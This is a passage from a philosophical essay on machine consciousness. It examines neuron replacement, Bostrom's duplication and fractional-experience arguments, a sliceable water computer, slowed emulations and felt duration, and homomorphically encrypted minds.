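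"For the subject", however, can mean either what she experiences or what she judges that she experiences, and the dispute is about whether these can differ. The realist is right that a lack of evidence for a difference doesn't show that there is none, but this gives no one a reason to believe that the switch makes a difference.

Dennett also argued that nothing has all the properties philosophers have ascribed to qualia, such as being private, indescribable and directly known. Chrisley and Sloman accept this but deny that it shows qualia don't exist. Ancient people had false beliefs about gold, but they were still talking about gold. Similarly, "qualia" may refer to whatever information-processing states cause people to talk about qualia, even if people are wrong about what those states are like. If so, a silicon circuit that preserved these states would also preserve the person's qualia.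 A realist who thinks experience is more than these states will say that Chrisley and Sloman are no longer talking about experience.

### Experience that might be shifting all the time

Evolution gives some support to Chalmers's warning that, if hidden physical detail affected experience, everybody's experience might be shifting all the time. We would expect evolution to keep the functions of neurons fairly stable, because animals depend on them, but we have no such reason to expect physical details that don't affect function to stay the same. People don't worry about this because they assume they would notice, but anyone who gives up that assumption for the switch can't rely on it here.

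How serious this problem is depends on the substrate view. If experience depended on the exact positions of molecules, it might change constantly. But if it depends on electrochemical signalling, as Block has suggested, the relevant mechanism works in much the same way throughout a person's life. Its molecules could change all the time without affecting experience, while replacing the mechanism with silicon would affect it. Chalmers thinks the functional level is the only principled place to draw the line. A general type of mechanism seems principled too, although its defender still has to explain why that type matters.

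The warning also doesn't prove that experience is stable. Chalmers says that we should take unnoticed shifts no more seriously than the idea that the world began five minutes ago. That seems sensible for shifts that nobody has reason to expect, but someone with an independent argument that experience depends on a particular mechanism would have reason to expect a change when that mechanism was replaced.

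### What reports can show

A spoken report, a guess and a confidence rating are all outputs of a person's functional organization. Let R(x) be all the reports that a system x would give in response to any series of questions. If F is detailed enough to determine behaviour, then for any two systems x and y:

F(x) = F(y) → R(x) = R(y)

Reports therefore can't show whether two functional isomorphs have the same experience, even if we ask better questions. Sperling's tones and the questions about the red line revealed more than an ordinary report because the extra information was already affecting people's brains.

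Brain scans don't avoid the problem either. Block discusses a patient with brain damage who could see a face or a house on the left when it was shown alone, but reported only the picture on the right when there were pictures on both sides. The visual pathway still responded to the unreported picture in the same place and with the same timing as when the patient reported seeing it. The scan alone can't show whether the patient experienced the picture without knowing it or whether experience requires something besides this activity. Kim and Chong argue that researchers should judge brain measures by how well they agree with reports and other behaviour that people associate with consciousness. They accept that this approach can't directly test claims about experience that is entirely independent of function.

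Block makes a similar point about the evidence that people can use information much more flexibly when they report experiencing it. To conclude from this that experience itself requires information to be available for such use, we would have to assume that there is no experience in the cases people don't report.

The experiments described here bear on Chalmers's premise, because they could have shown that people often miss large, sudden changes in the very thing they are attending to, and they didn't. But in these experiments the brain's functional states change along with what the person sees, which is presumably why she can notice the change. Someone with a substrate view can accept that people are good at noticing such changes and still deny that they would notice one that left their functional states as they were. So both Chalmers's premise and the claim that the apple would turn blue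 go beyond the evidence.

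## Thickness, copies, speed and encryption in machines running one program

Replacing neurons with silicon changes what a brain is made of. The emulation's technicians could make less drastic changes, such as fitting thicker wires, building a second identical computer, slowing the clock that sets the program's pace, or encrypting the memory. Each step of the program would have the same result as before, and the emulation would report no difference.

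If F fixes experience, the apple looks red throughout. But F describes a single system and does not specify how many systems fit it or how many seconds a step takes. So F could fix what the emulation experiences without fixing how many minds there are or how much experience they have in total.

### Two brains in the same state

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences (Duplication) or share one (Unification). Both views are compatible with the claim that F(x) = F(y) implies M(x) = M(y), since they agree that things feel the same to the two brains and disagree only about the number of experiences.

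Bostrom argues for Duplication by describing what would follow if Unification were true instead. Copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, and torture would be less bad if the victim happened to have an exact copy on another planet. If the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thinks the astronomical data suggest, random processes will almost certainly have produced every possible human brain state somewhere. Nobody could then cause any pain if Unification were true, because every possible pain would already exist.

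Unification would also make it hard to learn from observation in such a universe. Suppose an astronomer measures the radiation left over from the Big Bang and reads 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. This is evidence that the temperature is 2.7, because if it is, far more observers will read 2.7 than 3.1. But if identical experiences count only once, the rare mistaken readings produce as many distinct experiences as the common accurate ones.

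Bostrom thinks such consequences help give the question its meaning, since physics alone doesn't tell us how to count experiences. A defender of Unification could explain why torture is wrong in another way, for example by saying that it wrongs a person whether or not it adds to the total of pain, but Bostrom thinks such explanations would be less natural. He also finds it odd that, on Unification, a brain might start to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that no other brain has ever been in, and stop two minutes later. This objection is weaker, because he defines Unification as the view that brains in the same state share an experience, so neither has to stop producing it.

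Zuboff was the only explicit defender of Unification that Bostrom found. In Zuboff's example, two identical brains lie at opposite ends of an operating table and receive the same signals. A surgeon swaps them a small part at a time. If you start as the brain on the left, no single swap moves you to the right, yet you end up there. Zuboff concludes that you were at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that there are two streams of experience throughout, one at each end, and that we can accept this without deciding which of them is you.

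### Cutting a wire lengthwise

If two computers have two experiences where one computer has one, there must be a point at which the second experience begins. Bostrom looks for it by turning one computer into two. Suppose that the emulation and a simulated apple run on a computer made of copper wires:

1. Current flows along a wire.
2. We imagine a plane that divides the wire lengthwise. No current crosses it.
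3. Someone inserts a thin sheet of insulation where the plane was.
4. Someone pulls the two halves apart and restores the original current and voltage in each.

Doing the same to every wire, memory register and logic gate produces two separate computers. Bostrom concludes that the second mind begins at the third step, when the insulation is added. Before that step, if something had blocked the upper half of the wire, current would have flowed around the obstacle through the lower half. Afterwards, each half can respond to its own inputs. The second mind can't begin earlier, when we only imagine a plane, and the fourth step only moves apart halves that already work independently.

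However, no current was crossing the plane even before the insulation was added, so the insulation prevents something that wasn't going to happen, like the metal that Maudlin hung between the gears of Olympia's spare copies. Anyone who thinks experience depends only on a system's actual activity therefore can't say that the insulation turns one mind into two. They must say either that there is still one mind after the third step or that there were two from the start. If the halves of an undivided wire can support two minds, its quarters can support four and its eighths eight, and a computer with thicker wires contains more experience.

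A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of consciousness in computers reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. He suggested that a large computer contains more consciousness than a small one running the same program because the large one's location takes less information to specify. But it is hard to see why a pain should be worse because the computer that feels it is easier to locate. A functionalist who accepts that unused connections can matter can say more simply that thickness makes no difference until the two halves of the wire can behave differently from each other.

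### Fractions of an experience

The technicians could also separate the circuits gradually, insulating one gate, then two, then larger stretches. Bostrom thinks a fragment of a second experience appears when a separated stretch is large enough to produce that fragment alone.

If they instead fill every slit at once with leaky insulation, which lets signals through with a certain probability, the whole circuit is partly separated and no fragment is separated first. Bostrom examines this problem in a simpler case, a single computer with unreliable parts. Suppose each gate gives the right output 99 per cent of the time. A gate would be right 1,000 times in a row in only about 4 out of every 100,000 runs (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004), but imagine that by luck every gate is right throughout the emulation's program.

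Whether the computer has implemented the program depends on how its parts work. If each part has a reliable core that a faulty switch sometimes disables, and no switch failed during the run, the program ran normally. If some switches failed but the resulting random outputs happened to be right, the computer only imitated the program. The parts might instead have no reliable core, only a basic tendency to give the right output 99 per cent of the time. We can then imagine a series of computers with less and less reliable parts, ending with parts whose outputs are unrelated to their inputs. Bostrom thinks it implausible that experience vanishes suddenly at some point in this series. He concludes that its quantity decreases smoothly, so that a lucky run might contain, say, 0.85 of an experience, in which red looks exactly as it does in a whole one.

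Bostrom explains a fractional quantity of pain by comparing it to a change in the number of sufferers. If two people have the same pain and one recovers, there is less pain, although the remaining pain feels no different. In the same sense, there is less pain when the quantity of one person's pain falls from 1 unit to 0.3. The comparison helps, but when one of two people recovers, we can say whose pain has stopped, whereas nobody's pain stops when the quantity falls to 0.3. Bostrom also mentions the option that it is indeterminate whether the unreliable computer implements the program. He thinks we could then introduce fractions to make the concept of a mind more precise.

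Bostrom uses the idea that experience can vary in quantity against Chalmers's fading argument. As silicon replaces Joe's neurons, the quantity of his experience could fall from one to zero while the colours stay as vivid as ever, so Joe would not be wrong about how anything looks to him. Mogensen replied to the same argument that it becomes indeterminate whether Joe has the experience, whereas on Bostrom's account there is a definite amount of it. However, Bostrom's fractional quantities come from unreliable parts, and Joe's chips are as reliable as the neurons they replace, so a defender of a substrate view would still have to explain why silicon should reduce the quantity. Bostrom claims only to have undermined one argument for Chalmers's principle, which he says may be plausible on other grounds.

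### Slicing a computer that runs on water

In 2022 Andrés Gómez-Emilsson and Chris Percy described a computer that someone could split in two and rejoin by pressing a button. A stream of water in a pipe stands for 1, and an empty pipe stands for 0. In an AND gate, two streams that flow at the same time collide, and the water collects in a cup around the output pipe. A single stream flows past the cup into a drain. Exchanging the drain and the output pipe gives an XOR gate, whose output is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The two gates together make a NAND gate:

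NAND(a, b) = XOR(1, AND(a, b))

With enough NAND gates and enough memory, one could build a computer that runs the emulation.

A slit runs along the middle of every pipe and gate, and a thin rigid sheet fits into it. Pressing the button slides the sheets in, splitting each stream into two thinner ones side by side. The front and back halves of the computer then carry out the same computation independently, and food colouring in one never reaches the other. Pressing the button again withdraws the sheets, and the streams merge. The amount of water stays the same.

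How many minds there are depends on whether we count runs of the program or types of computation.

| State of the computer | Counting runs | Counting types |
|---|---|---|
| Sheets out | 1 | 1 |
| Sheets in | 2 | 1 |
| Each part halved ten times | 1,024 | 1 |
| Sheets in, with a slight change to one half | 2 | Depends on how different two types must be |

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy object that, if we count runs, sliding in some sheets creates a rich new conscious life without adding any matter to the computer. They call this a consciousness-multiplying exploit.

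Counting types avoids this result only while the halves are identical. If any difference makes a new type, a tiny disturbance in one half creates a second mind, which is as strange as creating one with a sheet. If a second mind appears only above some threshold of difference, a tiny disturbance at the threshold still creates one. The remaining possibility is that the second mind appears gradually, but then we have to say what a fraction of a mind is and which half is adding to the other.

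Counting types also has odd moral consequences. Suppose three people are suffering in slightly different ways. If someone made their states identical, there would be one experience of suffering instead of three, even if one of them had to suffer more to match the others.

A functionalist can count runs and accept the exploit. No known law requires the amount of experience to stay the same when the amount of matter does. The sheets also make a considerable physical difference, since afterwards two systems can respond to different inputs. The number of things often jumps when the things themselves change continuously, as when a drop of water stretches until it breaks in two. This is a reply to Chalmers's complaint, which Gómez-Emilsson and Percy mention, that a sudden loss of experience would be a jump unlike any in the known laws of nature.

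Rejoining the halves is harder to accept. If the sliced computer has 1,024 minds, removing all the sheets leaves only one, although the computer still outputs everything they were saying. Someone who counts runs has to decide whether this kills 1,023 of them, and F doesn't settle the question.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy find it more promising to tie experience to the energy and shape of a physical field. Slicing would then divide the experience into smaller amounts instead of multiplying it. But on this theory, a brain that put more energy into its fields to do the same work might have more experience than an ordinary one, and we have no evidence for that either.

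### Running at half speed

Suppose the technicians halve the computer's speed while the emulation looks at a simulated apple, which slows down too. (A real apple rolling past the camera would seem to move twice as fast, so the inputs would be different.) The program goes through the same states in the same order, and the emulation can't tell that anything has changed. If it has a toothache that lasts a fixed number of steps, is there as much pain as before, or twice as much because the toothache now lasts twice as long?

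Many people think that changing the speed at which a machine runs a program doesn't change how much experience there is. A Turing machine's table determines the order of its states but not how long each one lasts. If the mind depends only on the computation, the length of a step shouldn't matter.

Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), questions this way of measuring pain. He distinguishes judged duration, which is how much time someone thinks has passed, from felt duration, which is how slowly time seems to pass. Judged duration clearly doesn't matter, since someone who is in pain for six minutes is no better off for always believing it was five. Mogensen thinks felt duration seems more important only because we don't know what it is.

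According to one theory, felt duration depends on how fast a person's thoughts move compared with events around her. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said that the few seconds before his car stopped seemed like five minutes. Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips attribute such reports to a burst of rapid thinking. Mogensen accepts that the theory may correctly describe what felt duration is, but he sees no reason why faster thoughts should by themselves make a pain worse.

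A second theory holds that experience consists of separate frames, like a film, and that an event feels longer if it fills more of them. In his summary of the paper, *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen says he can think of only one plausible reason why the number of frames would matter. If there are gaps between frames, packing more frames into a minute could fill more of that minute with pain, but the pain would then be worse because it took up more clock time.

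Running the computer at half speed doubles the clock time of the toothache. On both theories, its felt duration stays the same, because the emulation's thoughts slow down along with the simulated world and the number of frames doesn't change. The emulation can't tell the difference, and many people take this as proof that the two toothaches are equally bad.

Mogensen replies with the example of two pains, one that stays exactly the same for one second and another that stays the same for two. We can match each instant t of the first pain with the instant 2t of the second, and the sufferer couldn't tell any matched pair apart. The two pains are therefore indistinguishable on a plausible account of what makes experiences so, yet the two-second pain is surely worse.

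A commenter on the summary answered that the numbers between 0 and 1 also match one to one with the numbers between 0 and 2, although the ranges differ. Mogensen pointed out that his account also requires the paired instants to be indistinguishable. This seems right, but the example still has a weakness, because we usually imagine a two-second pain in someone whose mind runs at normal speed, so she has twice as long to think about how much it hurts. In the slowed emulation, these thoughts also take twice as long.

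Another commenter noted that halving a processor's clock speed lengthens the pauses between signals but doesn't slow the signals themselves. If the emulation feels nothing during the pauses, the total time it spends in pain, as measured by an outside clock, doesn't increase.

| How we measure the toothache | Amount at half speed |
|---|---|
| By steps of the program or moments of experience | The same |
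| By clock time | Twice as much |
| By clock time, leaving out the pauses between signals | The same |

A reader discussing an earlier draft imagined two brains that go through the same physical events, one at twice the speed of the other, and thought that any plausible theory should assign the same value to both experiences. Mogensen replied that he had no argument against this, but that a model of computation can't support it, because the model leaves out time and experience takes time. That is a fair criticism of the argument from Turing machines, but it doesn't show that clock time is the right measure.

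Relativity complicates clock time as well, because observers who move relative to the person in pain measure a different duration, as Mogensen notes in an earlier version of the paper. The natural solution is to use a clock that travels with her. For the emulation, this would be a clock beside the computer, which shows twice as much time when the technicians halve its processing speed.

The dispute matters most for comparisons between different kinds of mind. Pied flycatchers, which are small birds, can detect flicker in a light that flashes up to 146 times a second, whereas people see a steady light above about 60. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated a 70 per cent chance that species differ in how they experience time in morally relevant ways, on the grounds that a faster rate of experience produces more moments of pain in the same event. Mogensen puts the chance at 10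 to 30 per cent, mainly because he doubts that such differences would matter morally. A computer could differ from a human brain much more than a bird's brain does, since its circuits can change state billions of times faster than neurons can react.

### Computing with hidden numbers

Encryption changes the computer's physical states more than slowing it down does. Some kinds of encryption let a computer calculate with numbers without ever holding them in unencrypted form. RSA, a system widely used to protect messages, allows this for multiplication. A toy version of RSA encrypts a number by raising it to the power of 3, dividing by 33 and keeping the remainder.

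| | Real number | What the computer holds |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 2 | 2³ = 8 |
| Second number | 4 | 4³ = 64, remainder 31 |
| Their product | 8 | 8 × 31 = 248, remainder 17 |

Someone who knows the secret exponent, 7, can decrypt the result. Dividing 17⁷ by 33 leaves a remainder of 8, which is 2 × 4. The method works because 2³ × 4³ = (2 × 4)³. It is a coincidence that 8 is also the encrypted form of 2. Anyone can work out the secret exponent here by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, but real RSA uses numbers so large that nobody knows how to factor them in a reasonable time with ordinary computers.

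RSA lets a computer multiply encrypted numbers but not add them. A fully homomorphic scheme allows both, which is enough to run any program on encrypted data. Craig Gentry proposed the first convincing one in 2009. Aaronson notes in *My long, complexity-theoretic journey* that nobody then knew how to break it, even with a quantum computer. An earlier result about quantum computers breaking fully homomorphic schemes covered only those that always encrypt a given message in the same way, so it doesn't apply to Gentry's, which makes random choices when encrypting.

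In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, a talk he described as entertainment, Aaronson considers a simulated person run in encrypted form, a thought experiment he credits to his former student Andy Drucker. An observer with the key can read off everything the simulated person says and does. To an observer without it, the computer seems to be shuffling random digits. Aaronson asks whether the simulated person is still conscious if everyone has lost the key.

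One commenter in the LessWrong discussion argued that the key only lets other people prove that the simulation is conscious. If an office worker loses the key while an encrypted assistant is solving a problem, he can no longer read the answer, but the assistant is unaffected. The commenter who linked consciousness to ease of location thought instead that an encrypted mind has less consciousness, and that the amount falls exponentially as the key gets longer. On that view, a 128-bit key might reduce the amount of consciousness in a toothache to less than 10⁻³⁸ of what it was without making the toothache feel any milder.

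### What an encrypted mind would know

Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* (2025), uses the example to argue that physics may leave something out. She is mainly concerned with beliefs. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The complete physical state of the world fixes every mental state, and a computer can have a mind.
2. Encrypting the computation doesn't remove the mind if the key is nearby. The decrypted results are the same, and they could include essays about consciousness.
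3. Moving the key a centimetre further away doesn't remove the mind either, so by repeated small steps the key could end up a light-year away.
4. Destroying the key at that distance makes no difference, because nothing that happens there can immediately affect the computer.
5. So there could be an encrypted mind with no key anywhere. It would know what it was experiencing, and perhaps the answer to a hard mathematical problem.
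6. No observer could efficiently work out what it knows, even from a complete description of the physical world.

"Efficiently" means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. Guessing a key is not efficient, because each extra binary digit doubles the number of possible keys. Taylor assumes that some fully homomorphic scheme is secure against any computer that physics allows. Most cryptographers think this is likely, but nobody has proved it.

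Taylor sees three ways to understand the result. On the first, even complete knowledge of reality and all the computing power reality has would not be enough to work out efficiently what the mind knows. On the second, reality can compute more powerfully than physics allows, just as we could break codes used by creatures in a simple simulated world. On the third, reality contains more information than physics records, perhaps including facts about large-scale patterns. She finds the first least intuitive, favours the view that the second or third is true, and concludes that strict physicalism is probably false.

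A reader of her post thought the first option was the most natural, because he saw no reason why someone who knew the physical state of his brain should be able to work out its contents efficiently. This seems the best reply. The prime factors of a 600-digit number depend only on the number, even if nobody ever finds them. Similarly, mental states can supervene on physical ones however long it would take to work out one from the other.

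Another reader compared the encrypted mind to a rainbow. Physics determines how a rainbow looks, even if working out its appearance from the positions of molecules is too complicated to do in practice, and nobody infers that rainbows go beyond physics. Taylor replied that if we couldn't work out the appearance efficiently, that would also be a reason to think there is more to reality than physics. She doubted that ordinary large-scale features are so hard to work out. For example, the current shape of a turbulent flow can be read from the positions of its particles, although its future is hard to predict. She is right that a rainbow's appearance is not known to be hard to work out in the way a code is, but the reader's main point doesn't depend on this. The difficulty limits what observers can find out, and a conclusion about what exists needs a further argument.

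Adele Lopez objected that there are many ways to map physical states to mental ones. She replaced the mind with a simulated robot that has sensors and knows a few facts about its surroundings. Some very contrived mappings might produce Taylor's paradox, but Lopez thought we could ignore these if we considered how much information each mapping takes to specify. This is a good reason to ignore a rock, because a mapping from a rock to the emulation would need a list about as long as the emulation's whole history. However, decrypting the emulation requires only a short program and a key, so the mapping is simple even though it is hard to find. To exclude the encrypted mind, Lopez would also have to limit how long it takes to find a mapping.

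By Chalmers's test, the encrypted computer still carries out the person's description. Each neuron's record is now a block of scrambled digits, and each new block depends on the blocks for the neurons that affect that neuron. If someone replaced an encrypted "silent" with an encrypted "firing", the later blocks would change to match. The answer is less clear on the mechanistic account. Many different blocks stand for "firing", and a decrypting device responds to all of them in the same way. Without such a device, perhaps nothing does. A functionalist could therefore reject Taylor's argument at the step where someone disconnects the device. But she would have to accept that disconnecting it ends the emulation's beliefs without changing anything inside the computer.

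### One run, two messages

Wegloop and Vach, in *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Taylor's. They use a simple scheme with a secret prime number p as its key. To encrypt a binary digit, add it to a multiple of p. To decrypt it, divide by p and keep the remainder. By choosing suitable multiples, someone can hide two different messages in the same numbers:

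| Number in the computer | Digit with key 3 | Digit with key 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 |

The computer carries out logical operations by ordinary arithmetic on these numbers. For example, it multiplies two numbers to get their AND. If it multiplies 10 by 16, the result is 160, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 0 when divided by 5. These are the right answers for both messages, since 1 AND 1 is 1, and 0 AND 1 is 0. The computer doesn't need either key to do this. Wegloop and Vach show that the method also works with large keys.

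Suppose one message is a video of someone asking the emulation its name, and the other is a video of a cat playing with yarn. A single run processes both, and each key decrypts the emulation's response to one of them. Wegloop and Vach argue that if producing a person's responses were enough to have her experience, the run would have to produce both the experience of hearing the question and the very different experience of watching the cat, which they treat as a contradiction. Someone might object that the right experience depends on how the encrypted numbers came about. Wegloop and Vach reply that the same numbers could have come from either video or from a random number generator, so it would be unclear which history produces which experience.

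But the run could produce two experiences in two minds without contradiction, and a functionalist already allows that one device can carry out several descriptions. The two computations here are as independent as the streams on either side of a sheet in the water computer. At each step, the remainders after division by 3 depend only on earlier remainders after division by 3, and likewise for 5. Changing a 10 in the computer to a 16 changes a digit in the second message but not the first.

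Wegloop and Vach anticipate the suggestion that a computation produces every experience we can interpret it as simulating. They object that a shaken box of sand would then produce all kinds of experiences, because some grains will match a simulated person's inputs and outputs by chance. This would be a serious problem if any match were enough. But unlike the computer, which would process any pair of videos correctly, the sand wouldn't respond correctly to different inputs.

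The ambiguity also depends on their scheme, which they admit may not be secure. In the discussion of Aaronson's talk, a commenter pointed out that the known fully homomorphic schemes need a public key during the computation. Without one, he argued, a single run could amount to a different simulation for every possible secret key. Under a standard scheme, the numbers that encode one emulation would therefore not also encode a second.

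Wegloop and Vach conclude that nobody can simulate a person's consciousness, and that a simulation's experiences, if it has any, will not generally be similar to the person's. But even if similar responses don't guarantee similar experiences, their conclusion doesn't follow, because a simulation may share more with the person than her responses. They admit that there may be other reasons to link particular algorithms with particular experiences. Block's lookup table has already led most functionalists to deny that the right responses are enough.
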